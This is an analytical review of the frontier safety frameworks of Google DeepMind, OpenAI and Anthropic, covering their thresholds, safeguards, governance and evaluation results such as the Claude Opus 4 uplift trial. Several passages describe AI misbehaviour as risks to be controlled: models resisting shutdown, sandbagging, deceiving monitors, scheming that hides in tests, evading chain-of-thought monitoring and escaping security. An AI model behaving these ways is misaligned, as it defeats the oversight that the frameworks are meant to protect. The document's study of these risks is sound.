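Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened the definitions to single out the threats that need the strictest governance. Expected harm takes into account both how bad an event would be and how likely it is, so it depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how good the defences are, as well as on the model. This ties the threshold more closely to what Google worries about, but makes it harder for an outsider to check. The new definitions dropped the tenfold reduction in the cost of cyberattacks and the doubling of AI progress, which had given readers some idea of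 scale.

The wording of the acceleration threshold also changed. In February, it covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. Since September, it has covered only one that "has been used" to do so. On a literal reading, a model that could accelerate development does not meet the definition until someone has used it that way and progress has sped up. Google can still act earlier, because its alert thresholds should give warning before a model reaches a CCL, and it can use evidence about its own research progress as well as test scores.

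Google recommended only Security Level 2 for manipulation because it expected the harm to develop slowly enough for society to defend itself. It called research on severe manipulation "nascent". In a March 2026 study, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned participants to AI with explicit steering, AI with non-explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI, then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour.

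Google downgraded its two instrumental reasoning thresholds to "illustrative only" and gave them no criteria for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. News coverage nonetheless concentrated on loss of control. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the framework now covered models that might try to stop people from shutting them down or modifying them.

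The AI research thresholds provided the firmer protection against misalignment. Flynn and colleagues pointed out that a company would probably integrate models at these levels into its own AI development, where misaligned behaviour could do damage without any outside attacker. Google therefore extended the safety case requirement to large-scale internal deployments of such models. It also closed the other gap in the approval rule by requiring an approved safety case before any external deployment of a model past a misuse threshold, not just before general availability.

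### When Google considers a risk acceptable

Version 3.0 also sets out when a model past a threshold may proceed. For deployment, Google must judge that its safeguards have brought the risk to an appropriate level. For security, the model must have the recommended level of protection, or Google must "otherwise assess" that its protection is adequate. Google gives two examples of when a lower level would be adequate: when it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, or when the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

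Google may also consider rival models when it judges deployment safeguards. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if a comparable public model has weaker protections. Anthropic ruled out this kind of comparison in its 2023 policy to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Google no longer explicitly mentioned putting development on hold. The acceptance criteria imply a similar limit, because they require adequate security for further development and an adequate safety case for release. The company acknowledged that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

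### Version 3.1: Tracked Capability Levels and "2+" security

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published on 17 April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are set below the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and cover harm that is "significant but not severe". A model at a TCL needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and a model at a CCL also needs a safety case.

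The company defined two TCLs. The CBRN TCL covers the same actors and scenarios as the CBRN threshold above it, but at a lower scale of harm. The Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL repeats the old definition of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word. Google removed Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 and merged misalignment and AI research into one field.

Google gave misalignment a less alarming label but made firmer commitments about it. It now promises periodic risk assessments for any model at the stealth TCL, covering high-risk internal uses as well. If the risk is unacceptable, Google will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring. It may also accept the risk because the model is very unlikely to be inclined to misbehave. A model with the relevant capabilities can therefore be approved on evidence about its inclinations, which may be harder for testers to establish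 than its abilities.

Google also replaced the category of "large scale" internal deployments with "high-risk" ones. These are uses by employees that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. The change makes sense because a model that writes security code for a small team could do more damage than one that summarises documents for the whole company.

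Google raised its recommendation for all three misuse thresholds to Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. Possible measures include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, identity checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. RAND designed SL3 against much the same attackers, but Google did not adopt SL3 for misuse. Google kept its earlier explanation of the CBRN level, that the people likely to benefit most are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft. It did not explain why the same reasoning now led to a higher level.

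*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, welcomed the TCLs and the stronger security but found several definitions too vague. Google does not explain what separates significant CBRN harm from severe harm, or which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth TCL. The reviewer also criticised a new governance section for not stating who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens if internal teams disagree. The section names no council, so it is less specific than the 2025 text. The reviewer added that external experts still had no defined role.

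These omissions matter because the framework leaves so much to the people who apply it. Google wrote in version 3.1 that it cannot always anticipate which safeguards future models will need, so it may choose the specific measures only "when a T/CCL is reached". The framework sets the thresholds, a recommended security level and the review steps in advance, and Google decides on the actual protections once the model exists.

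### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaches an early-warning value

Google's first reported early warning concerned cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for Cyber uplift 1, meaning it might reach that CCL before the next assessment. Outsiders could not check the model's safety results at first. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limits, although a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming" a week earlier. Google said it had tested the model before release.

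Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a more capable version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several hypotheses in parallel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. Google did not know whether it had reached the CCL itself.

The company combined several kinds of evidence, all from tests without the new safeguards:

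- On multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on every benchmark reported.
- Experts judged its answers to open questions often more detailed than those of earlier models, and sometimes more accurate. But it did not consistently help with all the critical steps of an attack.
- Eight internal and seven external experts worked through specific attack scenarios with the model. They then estimated how much time it would save an attacker and how much it would raise the chance of success.
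- Independent testers found some answers specific enough to act on, but also errors that only an expert would notice.

The scenario exercise and the model's general abilities counted most. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without AI, but estimated that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The result is informative, but it rests on fifteen people's estimates rather than an experiment in which novices tried the task.

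Google took what it called a precautionary approach and released the model with additional safeguards:

- Its experts and outside partners mapped the bottlenecks in each attack, the difficult steps that an attacker cannot skip.
- Safeguards in the model and in the surrounding system blocked help with those steps, while limits on the number of requests made it harder to extract information bit by bit.
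- An automated system reviewed usage after the fact and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers, including CBRN specialists.
- The company could disable the accounts of serious offenders.
- Red teams tried to defeat the safeguards, including with universal jailbreaks.

Google wrote an internal safety case, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. Google did not change its security because it already had the recommended security level, SL2, in place.

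In this case, Google used its judgment and did more than the text required. Version 2.0 required a safety case for models that had reached a CCL, and Google prepared one because it could not rule out that its model had done so. But the public had to take the safety case's conclusion largely on trust, because the company withheld its threat models to avoid helping attackers and the model card does not report how often red teams got past the safeguards.

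Deep Think was further from other thresholds. It met the alert threshold for cyber uplift, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had, but solved only 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a test of key hacking skills. Google responded with safeguards and more frequent testing. The model fell short of the alert threshold on AI research tasks, and it passed only 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth.

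### Gemini 3 Pro: a newer model below a redefined threshold

Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reported that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the CBRN threshold. It also reported that the newer Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the CBRN alert threshold.

Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. Between the two models, version 3.0 of the framework had taken effect, with thresholds that Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. The company now asked whether a model would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Its red teams found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time, and that its answers on biological, chemical and radiological weapons lacked the detail that less skilled attackers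 would need.

Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, in which novices used either language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or only the internet. Such a trial addresses the main weakness of the evidence on Deep Think, because written questions cannot easily assess practical laboratory skill. The new assessment may well be more accurate, but Google changed both the threshold and its methods between the two models, so their different results cannot show whether the risk had fallen. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

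In cybersecurity, the scores rose sharply but the classification stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the original key skills test but completed none of 13 in a new version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model met the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of the next model's documentation, reports that this model also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and that the safeguards remained active.

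## OpenAI: from risk scores after mitigation to capability thresholds with safeguards

Anthropic's first policy used the same labels for models and safety measures, while Google DeepMind's first framework listed models and measures separately without linking them. From December 2023 until April 2025, OpenAI graded each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them, and used the second grade to decide whether it could release the model. In April 2025 it stopped grading models with safeguards and began assessing the safeguards themselves.

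### The beta framework: four categories and four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, defined four risk levels for each of the four categories of catastrophic risk the company tracked: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A Low model added little. In the CBRN category, for instance, it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. The table paraphrases the other levels. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

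| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for instance more than twice as fast at key tasks | Develops high-value exploits against well-protected targets by itself, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
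| CBRN | Helps existing experts to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training to create a known one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enables anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Persuasion | Persuades as well as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
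| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or solves well-specified coding tasks | Carries out open-ended machine-learning tasks that bring self-improvement significantly closer | Survives and replicates profitably on its own, escapes under current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI described these levels as speculative and expected to revise them often. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, welcomed the document in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023) but found it vague in several places. He also thought the Critical levels and the High level for autonomy were set too high for a danger where one mistake might be irreversible.

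### Which score governed what

OpenAI planned to base the pre-mitigation score on the worst case it knew of, testing models without safeguards and using prompts and fine-tuning tailored to the particular misuse. It would then run the same tests with safeguards in place to get the post-mitigation score. It would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled.

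The two scores fed into three rules:

- Security followed the pre-mitigation score. If a model reached High in any category, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to harden its security so that nobody could get around the safeguards by stealing the model.
- Deployment followed the post-mitigation score. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below in every category.
- Further development also followed the post-mitigation score. OpenAI could continue only if the model scored High or below, although work that made the model safer could go on regardless.

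For a model with a Critical pre-mitigation score, OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that the model would not start tasks at that level of risk unless someone explicitly told it to. The company did not say what would count as such evidence.

These rules were still in force in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated the limits on deployment and development in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit.

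### A model that is High before mitigation and Medium after

The beta contains a worked example about persuasion. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which runs the tests, finds that a newly trained model scores High without safeguards. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts from across the company, accepts the evidence. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft by anyone likely to want it, probably including foreign disinformation groups, and hold back the release until safeguards have brought the score down to Medium.

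The Preparedness team proposes a set of safeguards, the group agrees, the company's leadership approves the plan, and the board does not overrule it. The team keeps testing the model with and without the safeguards for the rest of its development. The model is still rated High without them but Medium with them. An outside audit confirms these ratings, provided that OpenAI can find qualified auditors, and the company releases the model.

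### One grade for ability and protection

A much weaker model might score only Medium in persuasion without any safeguards. Under the deployment rule, OpenAI would treat it the same as the model in the example, because both score Medium after mitigation. But if someone bypassed the safeguards, the stronger model would again persuade like a country-wide change agent, while the weaker one would be no more dangerous than before. The two models' pre-mitigation scores would differ, but the deployment rule used only the post-mitigation score, which combined what a model could do with how well OpenAI had restrained it.

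Running the same tests before and after adding safeguards was also a poor way to measure how well the safeguards worked. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions about weapons correctly, and after refusal training it answers only 4. The lower score shows that the model usually refuses plain requests, but it reveals little about how long a determined attacker would need to find a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman made this objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), an online commentary, and called the method "totally inadequate". OpenAI had also intended to look for the worst known case in the safeguarded model, which could have included jailbreaks, but it did not describe how it would do so.

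Other safeguards would not have affected the test results. OpenAI suggested that releasing a model only to trusted parties might be enough to lower the risk to Medium. Restricting access and banning abusive accounts both change who can use the model without changing its answers. To account for these safeguards, OpenAI would have had to adjust the score by judgment, although it had presented the score as a test result.

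Even the pre-mitigation score could depend on security as well as on the model. A model could reach Critical autonomy by being able to escape "under current prevailing security", so better security could have lowered the score of an unchanged model. Google DeepMind later had the same difficulty with a threshold that depended on how well its monitoring worked.

### Version 2: two thresholds for the model alone

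Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, uses the labels High and Critical only for what a model can do. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and OpenAI no longer scores the safeguarded model. In the changelog, OpenAI called its earlier practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed".

A capability is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a qualitatively new route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

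| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
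| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
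| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

OpenAI kept the names of the two upper levels but moved several of the boundaries. A model that enabled people without any training to create a known biological threat was Critical in the beta but is High in version 2. The Critical level in cybersecurity became easier to reach, because version 2 requires a model to break into "many" critical systems, while the beta required all software. The Critical level for AI research became harder to reach. The beta's example was a model that could find and validate a doubling of computing efficiency by itself, which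 is well short of a superhuman scientist. A High rating from 2024 is therefore not directly comparable with one from 2026.

The speed test for self-improvement would also give a late warning. OpenAI's example is a model that produces an advance comparable to that from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that such an advance took about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If the "several months" in the test means three, roughly three such generations would pass before the company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and the superhuman research agent the leading one, so the test is best understood as a backstop.

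### What OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm. The harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts as new if nobody could have caused it with the tools available in 2021.

Capabilities that fall short of these criteria but still worry the company became Research Categories, for which it studies the threat without setting High and Critical thresholds. There are five:

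- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or underperforming on safety tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving a monitor
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI split the old autonomy category to make this list. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category because a sudden acceleration in AI might be irreversible. It did not track the other autonomy threats because it judged its accounts of them too immature. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI said that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting, and that anyone building one still needs fissile material and specialised equipment.

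OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. It argued that many of persuasion's dangers require society-wide solutions, and wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria, without saying which one it fails. The company planned to address it through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal. Other critics objected that OpenAI was thinking of ordinary propaganda, whereas its own Critical level had described a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Harm from such a model might well be irremediable, because the people who could stop it might be among those it had persuaded. This is a good argument against dropping the Critical level, but a weaker one against dropping Medium, which covered models about as persuasive as a newspaper column.

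OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels from every category because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, presents the two remaining levels as clear thresholds tied to specific commitments. OpenAI's reason for the removal is mostly accurate, since neither Low nor Medium had triggered any action. But the four levels had let outsiders see how close a model was to High. Now a model described only as "below High" could be far from the threshold or almost at it.

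### The safeguards that each High threshold triggers

Version 2 names the kinds of safeguards that a model needs once it reaches High.

| High threshold | Security controls | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
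| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

An appendix describes each kind. For malicious users, OpenAI must identify every plausible known route to severe harm and show that at least one of three claims blocks it:

- Robustness means that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model. OpenAI might train the model to refuse, filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and harden the model against jailbreaks. It could check the result by measuring how much effort red teams need to succeed.
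- Usage monitoring means that OpenAI catches misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. It might use classifiers, human reviewers and account bans, and measure how reliably they detect red teams and how fast staff fix a known jailbreak.
- Trust-based access means that the people who can use the capability will not misuse it. OpenAI might verify identities and widen access in stages while watching for abuse.

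The second and third of these claims cover protections that the old post-mitigation tests could not register.

Five claims can support the case that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. The model may lack the ability to act autonomously. It may hold to human values even in unfamiliar situations, or it may reliably follow instructions that rule out the harm. People and other AI systems may supervise it well enough to stop harmful actions. The system around it may deny it what it would need to cause the harm, such as internet access or login credentials. To test the supervision, red teams could train a hostile agent or pose as one, then count how often the monitors notice.

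The security list is longer and more conventional. It includes threat models, layered defences, encryption, multifactor authentication, access only for staff who need it, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock incident response and independent audits. OpenAI says it "will require" these practices for High models, but calls the other safeguards illustrative.

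A model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement needs only the security controls. OpenAI treats that level as an early milestone, by which it must have made significant progress on the larger safety and security investments that Critical self-improvement would require. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that OpenAI also required safeguards against misalignment when using such a model internally. This is reasonable because a model that does a research engineer's work could introduce faults into the systems it helps build, which security against theft would not prevent.

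### Two reports and one advisory group

OpenAI assesses the model and the safeguards in separate documents, and notes that this parallels Anthropic's practice. The Capabilities Report, which replaced the Scorecard, compiles the results of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to show that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. After reading the report, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. A high test score is not enough to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, because the group also weighs how sound the tests were and what other evidence shows.

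The Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur in the planned release, the safeguards that address each one, how effective those safeguards are, the risk that remains, and any notable limits of the evidence. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and also considers the baseline risk from comparable models at other companies. It can recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or call for stronger safeguards or different release conditions. Under a separate clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker protections.

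The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The beta had similar rules, except that the whole board was to receive the documents without having to ask. OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside checks. In 2023 it wrote that independent third parties would audit its scores, but in version 2 it says it will work with outside testers if it judges that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Stein-Perlman called this weaker but more honest, and alleged that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise.

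In a biological counterpart of the persuasion example, OpenAI would now rate a model that can help novices create a known pathogen as High, and the rating would stay High after release however good the model's filters were. OpenAI would record that ability in the Capabilities Report and would have to explain in the Safeguards Report why novices will not be able to use it. A critic could dispute the second report without disputing the first.

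### How much risk is sufficiently little?

When OpenAI dropped the post-mitigation score, it also dropped a fixed target for safeguards. The beta required safeguards to reduce the risk to Medium, a level it defined. Version 2 requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without defining that phrase. Stein-Perlman thought the new framework had a more sensible structure and was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But he found the standard so vague that it would fit any dangerous capability at any level, and concluded that the text was not much of a commitment.

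His complaint is largely justified, but numerical targets may well exist, because OpenAI must choose a method of measurement and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The company sets these targets for each release, and the framework neither states them nor commits OpenAI to publishing them. The old written target was also less reliable than it looked, because OpenAI checked it with a test that it later disowned. OpenAI's measurements have since improved.

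One of Stein-Perlman's two further objections to the safeguard lists concerned security. OpenAI lists principles such as limited access but does not say which attackers they should stop, so a reader cannot tell whether they are meant to stop a criminal gang or an intelligence agency. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard and the RAND levels both specify the attackers, so an outsider can at least ask whether a company plans to defend against sufficiently capable ones.

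The other concerned evidence about misalignment. OpenAI suggests that red-teaming, user reports and the record of earlier models could show that a model has good values. But a model that was scheming, meaning that it concealed its aims from its developers, might behave well in every test and do something catastrophic only rarely, after release, so behavioural tests would offer little reassurance. OpenAI lists the undermining of safeguards as a Research Category and says that the case for its safeguards must withstand any such tendency it discovers, but this does not cover tendencies it fails to discover. The claims about supervision and restricted access are less vulnerable because they do not assume that the model has good values, but OpenAI may choose which claims to rely on.

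### When do the misalignment safeguards apply?

The main table requires safeguards against a misaligned model only at the High threshold for cybersecurity, and only for "large-scale internal deployment". Three other passages complicate this rule.

In the same row of that table, OpenAI describes the underlying danger as a model that bypasses its technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This could mean that a model with High cyber ability but little autonomy needs no such safeguards. But under long-range autonomy, the table of Research Categories lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response for a model at High or Critical in *any* tracked category, which would include biology. OpenAI heads that column "potential response", however. It also opens the appendix by saying that several of the tracked capabilities are dangerous in a misaligned model, without saying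 which.

Stein-Perlman described most of this ambiguity and could not resolve it. He noted that it was also unclear when, or whether, OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy. This uncertainty would let a company that wanted to avoid the extra work defend the narrowest reading, under which the work is required only if a model has both abilities and is widely used inside the company. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that version 2 still improves on the beta's treatment of alignment, which was only one sentence long.

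### Critical: a duty to halt, with the safeguards left blank

At the Critical threshold in all three categories, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The only addition is in biology, where OpenAI also promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

This requirement to halt development is the firmest rule in the document, and in one respect it is stricter than the beta, which let development continue once safeguards had reduced the score to High. But it applies only until OpenAI writes the missing safeguard standard for Critical models, and the framework sets few conditions for that standard. The safeguards must protect a model during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and must hold up against malicious insiders, outside attackers and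 misalignment. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025 and expected to update the framework before it had one. Anthropic had made a similar promise about ASL-4 and later abandoned the level.

### Does the text guarantee anything?

The most sweeping criticism is in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). The paper borrows a method from the study of how objects shape what people do with them. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. The researchers classified each passage of version 2 by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, or discourages or refuses it. They also compared the tracked categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into 24 groups.

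They found that OpenAI requests tests for a small minority of these risks but does not require any. They also concluded that the framework encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models over the objections of the Safety Advisory Group.

The paper's title finding depends partly on how Coggins and colleagues define a demand. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they describe the framework as materially nothing more than a PDF file. By that standard no voluntary policy demands anything, so the finding does not distinguish OpenAI's text from a stricter one. The count of neglected risks has a similar weakness, because OpenAI deliberately limited the framework to very large harms, and it tests for bias, false statements and other faults elsewhere. The beta had already openly allowed the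 release of Medium models, so deleting the label hardly encourages it further.

The finding about the chief executive is stronger because the framework explicitly states this power, though readers who focus on the table of thresholds could easily miss it. The board can still reverse a decision, but Coggins and colleagues doubted its independence, partly because they believed the chief executive helped lead its safety committee. Their source was OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which is weak evidence of who sat on it in September 2025.

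### A rewrite in progress and a second framework for regulators

OpenAI was still citing Version 2 on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

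In early November 2026, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page did not include a new version of the framework. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. Under this arrangement, every release has safeguards against misalignment, whereas version 2 had clearly required them only for some internal uses. However, the document describes the company's practice and does not replace the framework's thresholds.

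In 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators. It serves as the document required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as the public summary required under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company says the Preparedness Framework continues to define its own approach to the most serious risks, including where it goes beyond what the law requires.

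The legal document covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. Its four categories are cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It sets three tiers for the first two. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow version 2's wording for High and Critical, respectively. Tier 1 restores a level below High, for models that offer little more than public sources or only minor help to experts.

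Persuasion returned as harmful manipulation, although OpenAI has set no tiers for it and still prefers monitoring for it after release to testing for it beforehand. OpenAI has set tiers for loss of control, but calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model reaches the second tier if its work on long, complex tasks is broadly equivalent to an expert's and it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. The Preparedness Framework places evading a monitor in a Research Category that has no threshold.

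Under the legal framework, OpenAI may not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and must document why it considers the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold. The section on safety measures does not assign particular safeguards to particular tiers, so readers still have to consult the April 2025 table to learn which kinds of safeguards a model needs at High.

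## Claude Opus 4: safeguards raised before the threshold was confirmed

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards, which it had never before applied to a model, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns giving people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for both models says the company could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and was applying ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

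### A decision that need not wait for a finding

Testers may need months to determine whether a model has a dangerous ability, but a company can choose safeguards before they finish. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using one label for both a model's abilities and its safeguards. It has since been able to run a model under ASL-3 safeguards without first determining whether the model has the abilities that would require them.

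Anthropic began preparing safeguards for Opus 4 before it had tested the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient, but had noticed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. It then decided to give its next top model stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary, because it wanted them ready before they became mandatory and expected to need practice in running them.

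Anthropic chose to prepare ASL-3 safeguards early, but by the time it released Claude Opus 4, its policy required them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the rule that the company must "act as though" a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive, so releasing it under ASL-2 would have broken the policy. The launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, presented the use of ASL-3 safeguards as a choice, since the policy allows a higher standard than the company is sure a model needs.

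A developer that applies a safeguard standard as a precaution must meet the same requirements as if it had confirmed that the model crossed the threshold, but it can reverse the decision more easily. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### The weapons-acquisition trial

Anthropic separates tests that can confirm that a model has reached a capability threshold from tests that can rule this out. Most are meant to rule it out. If a model fails a task that any dangerous model could do, it is not dangerous in that way. Passing such a task proves little, because a real attack requires much more. To confirm that a model has reached the threshold, testers need harder tasks and usually a trial with human participants.

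Anthropic ran one such trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people, hired through two outside firms, had up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model that had extended reasoning and research tools but no safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. Anthropic wrote on its page about this research that it compares models with the internet because that is the most easily accessible alternative.

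| Group | Average score | Uplift (score divided by the control group's) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had derived two limits from its threat analysis. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to that limit to rule the threshold out. This was sensible given how small the groups were. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of about 2.9.

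The trial could help to rule out the threshold, but its upper limit was of little use for confirming that the model had reached it. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper limit, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the gap between the two groups' scores, that limit was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible gap was 0.75.

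All participants, including those using Opus 4, made critical errors in their plans. Anthropic also acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which requires materials, persistence and hands-on laboratory skill. Still, few companies had even this kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic.

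### Conflicting results from the other tests

Anthropic also tested the models directly, without human participants. The table shows the main tests it used for the CBRN-3 threshold.

| Test | Limit | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, each combining biological design with laboratory protocols | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
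| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% | Better on 17 | Better on 17 |
| Designing DNA that would both assemble correctly and evade suppliers' screening | Success with at least one of ten pathogens | None | None |
| Four public tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close to human level on three |

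On one of the virology tasks, Opus 4 scored above the limit meant to show that a model had reached the capability threshold. The score was based on the best of five attempts, and Anthropic treated it as a reason for greater concern, not as proof. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the questions about biological weapons than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

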